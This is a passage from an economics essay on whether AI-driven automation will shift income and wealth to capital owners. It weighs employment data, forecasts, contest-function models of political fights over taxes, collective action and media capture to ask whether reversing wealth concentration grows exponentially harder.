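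All these estimates come from economies in which machines needed people to run them. A warehouse that doubles its forklifts must find more drivers, and data from such warehouses can't show what would happen if forklifts drove themselves. The old pattern might even continue until shortly before machines could do the whole job. Suppose a legal memo takes nine hours to draft and one hour to check. If software drafts it for almost nothing, nearly all the remaining cost is the checker's pay, so labour's share of the cost may rise. Once software can do the checking too, that share falls to almost nothing. The low estimates are good evidence that σ is below 1 today, but little evidence of what it would be in an economy where machines can do every job.

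### Fewer openings for young workers

The best-known recent evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

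Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Employers did this mostly by hiring fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and departures fell in both exposed and unexposed jobs. Base pay did not adjust in the same way.

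Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, to separate tasks that people hand over to Claude from tasks they do with its help. Employment of the youngest workers fell most in occupations where people handed tasks over, while employment was flat or rising in those where people worked with Claude, especially for experienced workers. AI may therefore be replacing beginners while making some experienced workers more valuable.

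Other things also changed after 2022. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed the drop on interest rates. Remote work is another possible cause, because beginners often learn from colleagues sitting nearby, and firms whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, in firms they could follow from 2018.

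| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Education | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Remote work, measured with data from Lambert and Schindler, explains less than a sixth of it. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after all three adjustments, the remainder could be due to chance. The education adjustment is hard to interpret, because graduates may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

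The timing also makes it harder to blame AI alone. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged during the pandemic, although by November 2022 they had returned to about the same relative positions as before. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) adds that two researchers in Denmark found similar declines among young workers but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

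Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. Both findings can be true, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café does not count as unemployed.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, its effect on the economy so far would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in exposed jobs in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those in exposed jobs comes to roughly 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. The decline matters more as a possible early sign of wider automation. If firms stop training beginners, they may have fewer experienced workers in ten years and a stronger reason to automate experienced workers' jobs too.

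The labour share has fallen further than one would expect from these job figures. Karger and colleagues put it at 55.5% in the United States in 2025. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share of income in American business outside farming recently reached 44%, compared with a historical range of 20 to 40% in developed countries. But by 2014 economists were already trying to explain the decline in labour's share, so generative AI can't have started it.

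### What economists expect by 2050

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, including Trammell, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public. Respondents made forecasts for the United States under their own expectations of AI, and again assuming rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance.

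| Economists' median forecast | Recent level | 2050 | 2050 with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the top tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The median economist therefore expects wealth to become more concentrated, but slowly. By the earlier formula for wealth shares, a rise from 71.2% in 2023 to 80% in 2050 implies that the top tenth's wealth grows about 1.8 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. If that gap then stayed the same, the top tenth would own 90% by about 2096. Without rapid progress, the implied gap is 0.7 points. The top tenth last held 80% in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's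 summary of the survey, so the country has before reversed a concentration as high as even the higher forecast.

The economists' written answers suggest that many of them expect firms to adopt AI slowly, which may explain their forecast that labour would still earn 45% of income twenty years after machines had surpassed people at most tasks. They pointed out that electric power and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that chips, energy and data centres may be in short supply. If they are right, 2050 may be too early for the outcome Trammell and Patel describe.

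The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. In the rapid-progress scenario, their pooled answers implied about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050. Respondents disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and people with unusual views may have been more likely to reply. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but could not adjust for unrecorded opinions about AI.

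*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts the wider argument into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to take over much office work within about a decade. The "patient" expect this to take several decades, because AI makes mistakes and firms are slow to reorganise. The "excited" expect AI to create more work than it destroys, because lower costs will let people buy more and firms will find new things for employees to do. Tawil cites a study in which Finnish manufacturers increased employment by 23% after buying automated equipment, because they used it to make new products.

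Some of the patient camp's evidence is already out of date. In April, Tawil cited poor results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The best score in March was about 0.5%, but in September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under its standard conditions. The argument about slow adoption is less affected, since better results on such a test don't lead organisations such as hospitals to rewrite their procedures.

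The excited camp's forecast could also come true even if labour's share of income falls. If a programmer earning $120,000 becomes a care worker earning $40,000, employment doesn't change, but that person's wages fall by two-thirds. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050.

### Billionaires and the price of shares

The economist Gabriel Zucman puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at $4.5 trillion in 2010, $14.2 trillion in 2024 and over $20 trillion in 2026. It grew by 8.6% a year until 2024 and has grown by more than 18% a year since. The total grows faster than a typical billionaire's fortune because it also rises whenever someone new becomes a billionaire. In June 2026, one person's fortune passed $1 trillion for the first time.

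Broader measures show much less change. According to Karger and colleagues, the wealthiest tenth of American households owned 73.2% of household wealth in 2013 and 2014, but 71.2% in 2023. Billionaires can increase their share of wealth while the top tenth's share stays level, so whether wealth has been concentrating depends on how small a group is measured.

Part of the recent rise in billionaire wealth comes from higher prices for AI-related shares, which can fall. The size of that part is hard to estimate because the share price of a carmaker or an online shop may also partly reflect hopes about AI. Suppose investors want a return of 7% a year and expect a company's dividends to grow by 2% a year forever. They will pay 1/(0.07 − 0.02) = 20 times next year's dividend. If they start to expect 3.5% growth, they will pay 28.6 times, and the founder's shares will be worth 43% more before the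 company has earned an extra dollar. That gain disappears if investors go back to expecting 2%. Billionaire wealth also grew by about 43% between 2024 and 2026.

Share prices might fall even if the optimism proves right. Trammell and Patel note that this could happen while dividends rise. If faster growth pushed up interest rates and investors wanted a 9% return instead of 7%, they would pay only 18 times the dividend in this example, less than they paid at the start. A market crash would therefore not show that the feedback step had failed. It would also leave some of the founder's power intact, because someone with 40% of a company's votes keeps them when the share price falls.

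### Whether large fortunes last

A group can keep pulling ahead in wealth only if it keeps earning higher returns or saving more than others. Norway has unusually good evidence on returns because it taxes wealth, so its tax office records what people own each year. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng et al., 2020) used twelve years of these records. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned yearly returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. The differences tended to persist, and children's returns resembled their parents'.

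Such a gap looks far larger than those in the earlier examples, but much of it reflects low returns among people with little wealth. Someone who owns little and pays interest on debt can have a very low return on net worth. The forecast of endless concentration depends on a lasting gap in returns between the very wealthy and ordinary savers, which is likely to be smaller. Piketty's data on university endowments are a closer comparison. The three largest endowments earned about 10% a year after inflation between 1980 and 2010, while those under $100 million earned about 6%.

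Fagereng and another group of economists studied how Norwegians save. Wealthy and ordinary households saved about the same share of their income, excluding gains in the value of their assets. Including those gains, the wealthy saved much more, because they held on to assets that kept rising in price. This supports Trammell and Patel's forecast, since the gap can widen without anyone being especially thrifty. But it also means that a lasting fall in asset prices would remove much of the difference.

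Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen to 19%, but this is only a rough guide to the advantage of large investors. The figure covers closely held companies of every kind, from family-owned building firms to AI start-ups.

Studies of families show that fortunes fade, though slowly. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins, in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012* (2015), used rare surnames to follow families through five generations of records of wealth at death. They estimated that between 0.70 and 0.75 of a family's advantage, measured in logarithms, passes to each new generation. At 0.7, a family that starts with 100 times typical wealth would on average go through these stages:

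| Generations later | Wealth compared with a typical family |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 times |
| 2 | 10 times |
| 3 | 5 times |
| 5 | 2 times |

The same families could pull ahead for ever only if this number exceeded 1. In England it has been well below 1 for 150 years, through calm periods as well as two world wars and very high inheritance taxes. But wealth can still become more concentrated while old families decline, if new fortunes are larger than the ones they replace.

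Some families also recover after large losses. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson found in 2021 that Southern slaveholders lost far more in the American Civil War than equally wealthy neighbours, yet their sons had almost caught up with the neighbours' sons by 1900. Marriages and connections to other leading families seem to have helped.

Neither pattern would necessarily hold under full automation, which Trammell and Patel expect to stop newcomers from overtaking old fortunes and to eliminate the wages that help ruined families recover.

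### Signs that capital no longer needs labour

Since past estimates can't show when σ will pass 1, the best evidence would be a change in how the economy behaves.

| What to watch | While capital needs labour | Once capital replaces labour |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income as machines accumulate | falls or stays level | rises |
| Return on additional capital | falls | holds up |
| Pay in exposed jobs | rises as workers produce more | falls towards the cost of a machine |
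| Who loses work | mostly beginners, through fewer openings | experienced workers too |
| What inventors try to save | labour | chips, energy and other capital |
| Where firms build | near suitable workers | wherever power is cheap and taxes are low |

The row about inventors follows from an example by Trammell and Patel. If a firm has a hundred workers and a thousand equally productive robots, making the robots 1% more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. The row about location already describes some data centres. American firms are building them in the Gulf states because of the oil there, and the local workforce has little influence on that choice.

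Pay does not yet show the pattern expected if AI were replacing workers. Karger and colleagues cite research showing that employment in sectors exposed to AI has lagged since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. Tawil recommends tracking wages together with output to distinguish firms that produce more with fewer but better-paid people from firms whose remaining staff compete with software on price.

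The first row gives a rough estimate of σ. Suppose capital per worker rises by 20% over several years. If capital's share falls from 44% to 42%, the production function implies that σ is about 0.7. If the share rises from 44% to 47%, σ is about 3. New technology can also change the share while σ stays the same, as Oberfield and Raval's work suggests it has done before, so a rise in the share would not be conclusive by itself. It would be much stronger evidence if returns on capital also held up and experienced workers in exposed jobs began to lose both pay and work.

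## Whether the effort of reversal grows exponentially

If the wealthy minority's wealth grows five percentage points a year faster than the majority's, the ratio between them grows exponentially. According to the strong version of the effort step, the effort needed to undo the imbalance also grows exponentially. Whether that is right depends on the method the majority uses, because outspending the minority on campaigns is a very different task from collecting a tax that is already law.

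A brief search found no one who has derived, or even stated, that the effort of reversal grows exponentially. Clarke and Whittlestone warned that cycles of inequality could become harder to break if AI created self-reinforcing feedback loops, but they gave no rate. 80,000 Hours thinks extreme concentration would "probably be hard to reverse". Other writers expect a cut-off. L Rudolf L fears that today's imbalances of power might be "amplified and then turned immutable". *A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that years, not decades, remain for structural change. The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* reports a simulation in which the chance to intervene ends around 2027. The forum rejected that post under its rule against text written with AI, and the date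 deserves little weight.

### A contest of spending

The strong claim is easiest to derive if money decides political fights. Economists model such fights with a contest function, which turns each side's effort into a probability of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, list applications from lobbying and lawsuits to wars and sport. The most common version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock:

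p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here p is the majority's chance of winning, x is what the majority spends, and y is what the minority spends. The exponent m measures how decisive spending is. When m is near zero, spending barely affects the odds, and when m is very large, the bigger spender nearly always wins. Equal spending gives even odds whatever m is.

Return to the minority that starts with 30% of all wealth and has a growth gap of 5 points. Suppose it spends 1% of its wealth each year on defending its position, and that the gap already allows for this. To keep the odds even, the majority must spend this fraction of its own wealth each year:

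f(t) = 1% × (0.3/0.7) × e^(0.05·t)

That comes to 0.43% at first, 5.2% after 50 years and 100% after about 109 years. The burden doubles every 14 years, so in this case the strong claim is correct.

In practice the majority would run out of money much earlier. In the original example it earned 8% on its wealth, saved half of that and lived on the rest. After about 45 years, matching the minority would take everything the majority lives on, and after about 59 years it would take the majority's entire income.

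It might decide not to match the minority and to spend 1% of its own wealth instead. Its chance of winning then depends on m:

| Years from the start | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70% | 84% |
| 50 | 30% | 16% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 11% | 1.5% | 0.02% |

When m is 1, the majority's chance equals its share of all wealth. A high m helps the majority while it is still the richer side, but later greatly reduces its chance.

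Campaigns depend on more than wealth, and Jia and colleagues describe versions in which one side gets more out of each unit of effort. Suppose the majority has so many volunteers that each dollar it spends is as effective as ten were before. With m at 1, it needs only a tenth as much money, but that amount still doubles every 14 years. The burden reaches 5.2% after 96 years instead of 50. A fixed advantage like this delays the burden, here by 46 years, and an equal improvement in the minority's methods would cancel the delay.

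Jia and colleagues also cover contests that can end in a draw. In politics a draw usually leaves the existing law in place, which suits whoever already benefits from it. If a win for reformers, a win for their opponents and a draw are equally likely, reformers succeed one time in three, even though the two sides are evenly matched.

### Where the derivation can break down

The burden grows only while the growth gap lasts. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts proportional growth in the absence of new policy: people's holdings of skills, machines and AI all grow, but each kind of asset stays as unequally distributed as before. With no gap, the majority's burden would stay at 0.43% indefinitely. Inequality could still rise for a while, because the paper also predicts that AI will be more concentrated than other capital, and capital more concentrated than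 skills. As income shifted towards AI, its owners would pull ahead until the shift was complete.

An Astral Codex Ten essay describes a similar pattern, in which fortunes grow rapidly just before AI transforms the economy and the distribution of wealth then stays roughly fixed. Reversal would become much harder during the boom, but waiting another decade after that would not make it any harder.

Accelerating growth could have the opposite effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens even when everyone follows the same path. Let a follower's economy have size E^(t^n) after t years, and let the leader be c years further along. The ratio of their sizes is

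R(t) = E^((t+c)^n − t^n)

If n is 1, growth is steady and the ratio never changes. If n is 2, E is 1.001 and the leader is five years ahead, the leader starts 2.5% larger and is 69% larger after 50 years, when the follower's economy is growing by about 10% a year. Over that period, the head start alone has the same effect as growing about one percentage point faster each year. The paper is about countries and companies. The effect on households is less clear, because someone who owns a small share of every company doesn't lag behind anyone.

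Money must also keep buying influence at any scale. In Tullock's function only the ratio of the two budgets matters, so $10 million against $1 billion gives the same odds as $10 billion against $1 trillion. Jia and colleagues describe a wider family of functions of the form f(x)/(f(x) + f(y)), where x and y are the two budgets and f can be any rising function, including one with a ceiling. Suppose f(x) = x/(x + 100), with spending in millions of dollars. If the majority spends $400 million and the minority $10 billion, f is 0.8 for the majority and 0.99 for the minority, and the majority wins 45% of the time. If the minority raises its budget to $100 billion, the majority's chance drops only to 44%.

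With a ceiling like this, the amount the majority must spend to be heard stops growing. Election advertising plausibly has such a ceiling, because voters see only so many advertisements and ignore most of them. Buying a television network or hiring half the country's tax lawyers may have no such ceiling.

The minority's wealth also raises what the majority can win. Suppose the two sides are fighting over a tax worth V, and each picks the budget that gives it the highest expected gain after costs. With m at 1, each side spends V/4 and has an even chance of winning, however unequal their wealth. For a tax of 1% of the minority's wealth, the majority would spend 0.11% of its own wealth at the start and 1.3% after 50 years. This share also doubles every 14 years. But the majority wins V half the time, so in any year it gets back an average of two dollars for every dollar spent. Its difficulty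 is finding the cash in advance. A poor client can solve that problem in a lawsuit by promising the lawyer a share of the award, but a campaign for a tax has no close equivalent.

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) goes further, arguing that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight. Hirshleifer uses this to explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor. Full automation might strengthen the effect, since people with no paid work to give up would lose little by campaigning. But Hirshleifer also found that the richer side gains ground when conflict is decisive enough. In Tullock's function that means a high m, and nobody has measured m for a political fight over AI wealth.

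### A law that the state can enforce

Now suppose the majority controls parliament, and the state can collect whatever the law demands. The simplest remedy is a single levy that restores the original distribution. If the minority's share of wealth has risen from s₀ to s, the levy must take this fraction of its wealth:

levy = 1 − s₀/s

Since s can never exceed 100%, a minority that started with 30% never has to give up more than 70% of what it owns to return to that share. After the levy, the same growth gap would open again, and the minority would be back at 84% in another 50 years.

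A yearly tax can prevent that. If the state pays the proceeds to the majority and the majority saves them, the tax rate that keeps the shares level is

τ = g × (1 − s)

where g is the growth gap. At the start this is 5% × 0.7 = 3.5%. The tax cuts the growth of the minority's wealth from 9% to 5.5% a year, and the payments raise the growth of the majority's from 4% to 5.5%. After 50 years the minority is so much richer that 0.8% of its wealth equals 4.2% of the majority's. A tax of 0.8% is then enough to make both grow by 8.2%.

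| Years of delay | Minority's share of wealth | Majority's yearly burden in the spending contest | Levy that restores 30% | Yearly tax that halts the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.43% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 25 | 60% | 1.5% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 84% | 5.2% | 64% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 98% | 64% | 69.5% | 0.08% |

The effort multiplies in the third column, while the levy rises quickly at first and then hardly at all, and the halting tax falls. The halting tax falls only if the majority saves some of what it receives. If the majority saved half, the tax would start at 4.1% and fall to 1.4% after 50 years. Even if it spent everything, the tax would stay at 5% rather than grow.

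The low figures for later years are a little misleading, because a 0.8% tax in year 50 only freezes the minority's share at 84%. To reduce the share, the majority would have to tax above the halting rate. A 3.5% tax introduced in year 50, with the proceeds saved, would take 32 years to cut the share to 50% and 63 years to cut it to 40%. If the majority waited until year 100, the same tax would take 37 years and 68 years. Waiting the extra 50 years therefore adds only about five years to the recovery, although people live with the more unequal distribution in the meantime.

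So the strong claim fails when the majority can pass a law and enforce it. The owners would surely resist a 64% levy harder than the 28% levy needed to restore the original shares after ten years. But their resistance matters only if they can turn it into votes, rulings or disobedience.

### How an enforceable law becomes a contest again

A tax on wealth has to get through a legislature and then survive in court. Suppose the majority must win three separate contests, one in each house of parliament and one before the judges, while defenders of the existing law need to win only one. Suppose also that the majority's chance in each contest equals its share of all wealth. It starts with 70% of wealth, so its chance of winning all three is 0.7³, or 34%. After 50 years that chance is 0.4%. Each extra contest where money counts makes the chance fall faster, and with three contests it eventually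 falls at three times the rate it would with one.

Capture of this kind can also widen the growth gap. The economist Paul Krugman describes the current concentration of American wealth as both a cause and an effect of policies that favour a tiny elite, such as low effective taxes on capital and weak enforcement of competition law. If the minority's political victories raised the gap from 5 points to 6, the majority's burden would double every 11.6 years instead of every 13.9. Part of the exponential growth would then come from politics, whereas in the first calculation it came entirely from the economy.

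Owners can also move their wealth out of reach. *A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation* argues that AI would shift the tax base from the wages of millions to the capital income of a few, who can shelter money abroad much more easily. The larger the fortune, the more its owner gains by moving it. If moving a fortune to another country costs $10 million in fees and trouble, the owner of $100 million needs nearly three years to recover that cost by avoiding a 3.5% annual tax, while the owner of $10 billion needs under eleven days. At 9% growth a year, $100 million becomes $10 billion in about 51 years, so an owner who once did better to pay the tax would eventually do better to leave.

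Data centres and power stations can't be moved abroad, however, so a country can tax them where they stand. Lawyers for the state and the owners would then argue over which assets count as being in the country and who really owns them. This would again be a contest of spending, but the state would have an advantage because its tax office can pay its lawyers out of the money it collects.

Automated force would be a more serious change, because machines would not refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do. *A Framework* argues that every successful revolution has depended on such refusals. French troops would not fire on the crowds, many Russian soldiers joined the revolutionaries, and East German border guards did not shoot when people came to the Berlin Wall. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that surveillance used to require millions of willing functionaries and might soon require very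 few people.

But obedient machines would make taxes easier to collect than they are today if an elected government commanded them. If private owners command them, or officials who no longer answer to voters, tax law binds only those who wish to pay. Whether automation makes reversal harder depends only on who commands the machines, and a country could settle that in a year or leave it open for a century.

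### Why large groups struggle to act

The analysis so far has assumed that the majority acts like one person with one budget. Apolte's objection that each person gains too little by joining a revolt also applies to lawful campaigns. The economist Mancur Olson set out the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He added that small groups can escape it, because one member may gain enough to make it worth doing all the work alone.

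A tax that takes $100 billion from 1,000 families and shares it among 100 million people would cost each family $100 million and give each citizen $1,000. Lobbying that changes the tax's chance of passing by one percentage point would be worth $1 million to a family and $10 to a citizen. The total at stake is the same for both groups, but a single family can sensibly hire a lobbyist, while citizens can do so only if they find 100,000 people willing to give $10 each.

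The effect on the odds can be large. Suppose, because of this problem, the majority fights as though the tax were worth a tenth of its true value. If both sides choose their budgets sensibly and m is 1, the majority wins about 9% of the time instead of half. It may even stop fighting. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, studied contests in which the difference between the two budgets matters, rather than their ratio:

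p = 1 / (1 + e^(k·(y − x)))

Here k sets how much a given difference in spending affects the odds. A side that spends nothing keeps some chance of success, which Hirshleifer thought realistic because it takes resources to track down and seize everything, even for an unopposed victor. In his example k is 0.04, and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, and the second does best by spending nothing and accepting a 6.7% chance. If people likewise didn't campaign for a wealth tax because the effort wasn't worth it, an observer could easily think they were content.

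Olson's problem doesn't grow just because time passes. This handicap existed before AI, and reformers have often overcome it. It would get worse if fewer families within the minority held the wealth. With ten families instead of 1,000, each would have $10 billion at stake and could pay for the entire defence alone.

Reversal could also get harder if the majority lost its old ways of organising. Olson thought large groups succeed when they can offer members something that outsiders can't have, or can make people join. Some unions did both, through agreements under which employers hired only members. Unions couldn't do this if no one had a job. *A Framework* adds that the engineers who build AI are well placed to object but have little reason to, since a dissenter risks a career and unvested stock for a benefit that everyone else would share. On the other hand, AI could do much of the dull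 work of organising. Voting has also always been a partial answer to Olson's problem, because it takes an hour and many people do it without calculating what they will gain.

### Resistance that looks hopeless until it succeeds

In the contest functions, a little more effort brings a slightly better chance of success. Revolts and mass protests often don't work that way, because people watch what others do before they join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard account in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his example, each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and soon all 100 are rioting.

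If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would start rioting and nobody would follow. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe one as a radical mob and the other as a peaceful crowd with a single troublemaker.

Larger crowds can behave just as abruptly. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of the population. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely thresholds vary, is 12 points, the unrest stops spreading after about 4% of people have joined. If it is 13 points, nearly everyone joins, even though the average threshold is the same.

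The economist Timur Kuran used this idea in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part. Under a repressive government, people hide what they think, so neither the rulers nor the opposition knows how close the country is to a revolt. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which about three-quarters of East Germans said they had been completely surprised.

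In these models, the effort needed to reverse an imbalance doesn't follow a smooth curve. Years of protest may achieve nothing visible before one more march brings down the government. A long record of failure is therefore weak evidence that an imbalance has become irreversible, and the absence of protest is weak evidence that people accept it.

Thresholds also show how effective surveillance could be. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, a government could prevent the entire riot by arresting only the person with a threshold of 0. AI that read private messages might find such people before they acted. As long as the system kept finding the first few, the government would not need more force each year as discontent grew. If the system missed them once, the government could face the whole crowd. Such control looks permanent while it works, as East Germany's did in 1988, the year before the Berlin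 Wall fell.

### Harder each year or impossible after a date

The claim that the majority must act soon is based on two different fears. One is that every year of delay makes reversal less likely, and the other is that at some point no effort will be enough.

In the spending contest, delay can greatly reduce the majority's chance of ever winning, even if its position worsens only gradually. Suppose the majority gets one chance every ten years to pass a major reform, each side spends the same fraction of its wealth, m is 1, and the attempts are independent. If the majority starts now, its chance of winning at least once, ever, is 98%. If it first tries in year 50, that chance is 37%, and in year 100 it is 4%. The chance of winning any single contest never reaches zero, but it falls so fast that even endless later attempts don't make up for missing the early ones.

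Under an enforceable law, the same delay does much less harm. The majority suffers the inequality while it waits, and needs a few more decades of taxation to undo it, but it can still do so. Delay therefore does the most harm where a growth gap persists and money continues to buy political results at any scale. A country that removed either condition would still have an unequal distribution of wealth, but no reason to expect the effort of reversing it to grow exponentially.

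Reversal would become impossible only after some further event, such as owners gaining control of automated police or a government cancelling elections and staying in power. Besides the loss of strikes and uprisings as weapons, 80,000 Hours gives two reasons why such a regime might outlast earlier ones. AI systems could preserve a dictator's aims indefinitely after the dictator dies, and a single power that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals to bring it down. Neither reason involves a gradual increase in effort. Reform by a majority could become impossible within a year without first becoming harder.

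Nobody knows whether or when a permanent lockout might happen, but if the chance is the same every year, the probability that reform is still possible falls exponentially. At a yearly risk of 2%, that probability is 82% after ten years and 36% after 50. At 0.5%, it is 78% after 50 years. How much delay reduces the chance of reform therefore depends on the yearly risk rather than on the size of the wealth gap. The measures needed to lower that risk depend on its source, since limits on campaign spending would do little if the danger lay in who commands the police, and strict civilian control of the police would not stop a rich minority from repeatedly winning lawful contests.

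## Whether manipulated information can block political change

A majority that can pass and enforce a tax still has to want it and act on that wish. A wealthy minority could interfere by controlling what people read and watch, persuading them against the tax, dividing or distracting them, or hiding how many others agree with them.

The more popular a reform is, the more voters a manipulation campaign has to sway to block it. If 52% of voters favour a wealth tax, changing the minds of two in every hundred voters produces a tie. If 65% favour it, the campaign has to change the minds of fifteen. An effect large enough to decide a close election may therefore be far too small to stop a popular reform.

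### Owning the channel

Media capture occurs when people with an interest in policy control what news outlets or platforms report. In Petrova's (2008) model, from *Inequality and media capture*, voters rely on the media to learn how well taxes and public projects work, and the rich can pay to change what an outlet reports. Petrova argues that the rich have more reason to pay as inequality grows, because more people then want redistribution.

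A simplified version shows how the incentive grows. Suppose a tax takes a fraction τ of everyone's income and the state shares the proceeds equally. If total income is Y, and a minority that makes up a share p of the population receives a share s of income, the minority's net loss is

τ·Y·(s − p) = τ·Y·G

where G is the Gini coefficient of income, as in the two-group formula given earlier. Take a total income of 1,000, a tax of 20% and a minority of one person in ten. If the minority receives 40% of income, it pays 80, gets 20 back and loses 60. If it receives 80%, it loses 140. When control of the main news outlet costs 100 and is enough to defeat the tax, buying the outlet makes sense only in the more unequal country.

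In Petrova's model, the rich can mislead voters even though voters know that the media may be biased. Suppose a public programme is equally likely to be useful or wasteful, and there is a 30% chance that someone has captured the outlet reporting on it. A captured outlet always reports waste, while an honest one reports the truth. A sensible voter who reads that the programme is wasteful should raise their estimate of the probability of waste from 50% to 77%. If the chance of capture were 90%, the same report should raise it only to 53%, so capturing an outlet is most useful when people think capture is rare.

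Petrova also found some support in data. More unequal countries tend to have less media freedom, and the link is stronger in democracies, where public opinion matters more to policy. The causation could also run the other way, since captured media might increase inequality by keeping taxes low. *Media Capture in a Democracy* (2005) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that bias becomes more likely as ownership of firms grows more concentrated.

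*Redistribution in a Model of Voting and Campaign Contributions* (Campante, 2011) describes a similar effect through donations. As inequality grows, redistribution first rises because more voters want it, then falls because the rich gain more influence over parties. Campante found that inequality raised contributions to Republicans but not to Democrats in American presidential elections.

Fox News provides better evidence on whether a channel changes votes, because in its first years some American cable companies carried it and others didn't. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared more than 9,000 towns and concluded in 2007 that its arrival had raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu estimated in 2017 that the effect had risen to more than six points by 2008, as the audience grew and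 the coverage moved further to the right. Half a point was more than enough to change the result in 2000, when 537 votes in Florida decided the presidency, but even a six-point shift would leave a majority in favor of a tax that 65% of voters wanted.

On social media, software chooses much of what each person sees. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on one of two feeds. An algorithm selected the posts in the default feed, and the other feed showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

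| Change, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right column are. The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after leaving the algorithmic feed. This may also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect. A law that made platforms turn off a biased algorithm might therefore not undo the effects it had already had.

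The experiment is weaker evidence about the wealthy minority. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change, and the effects appeared mostly among Republicans and independents. People who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may also react differently from other users. Gauthier and colleagues did not show that X's owner had tuned the algorithm to favour his own interests. They cite research finding that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, under different ownership.

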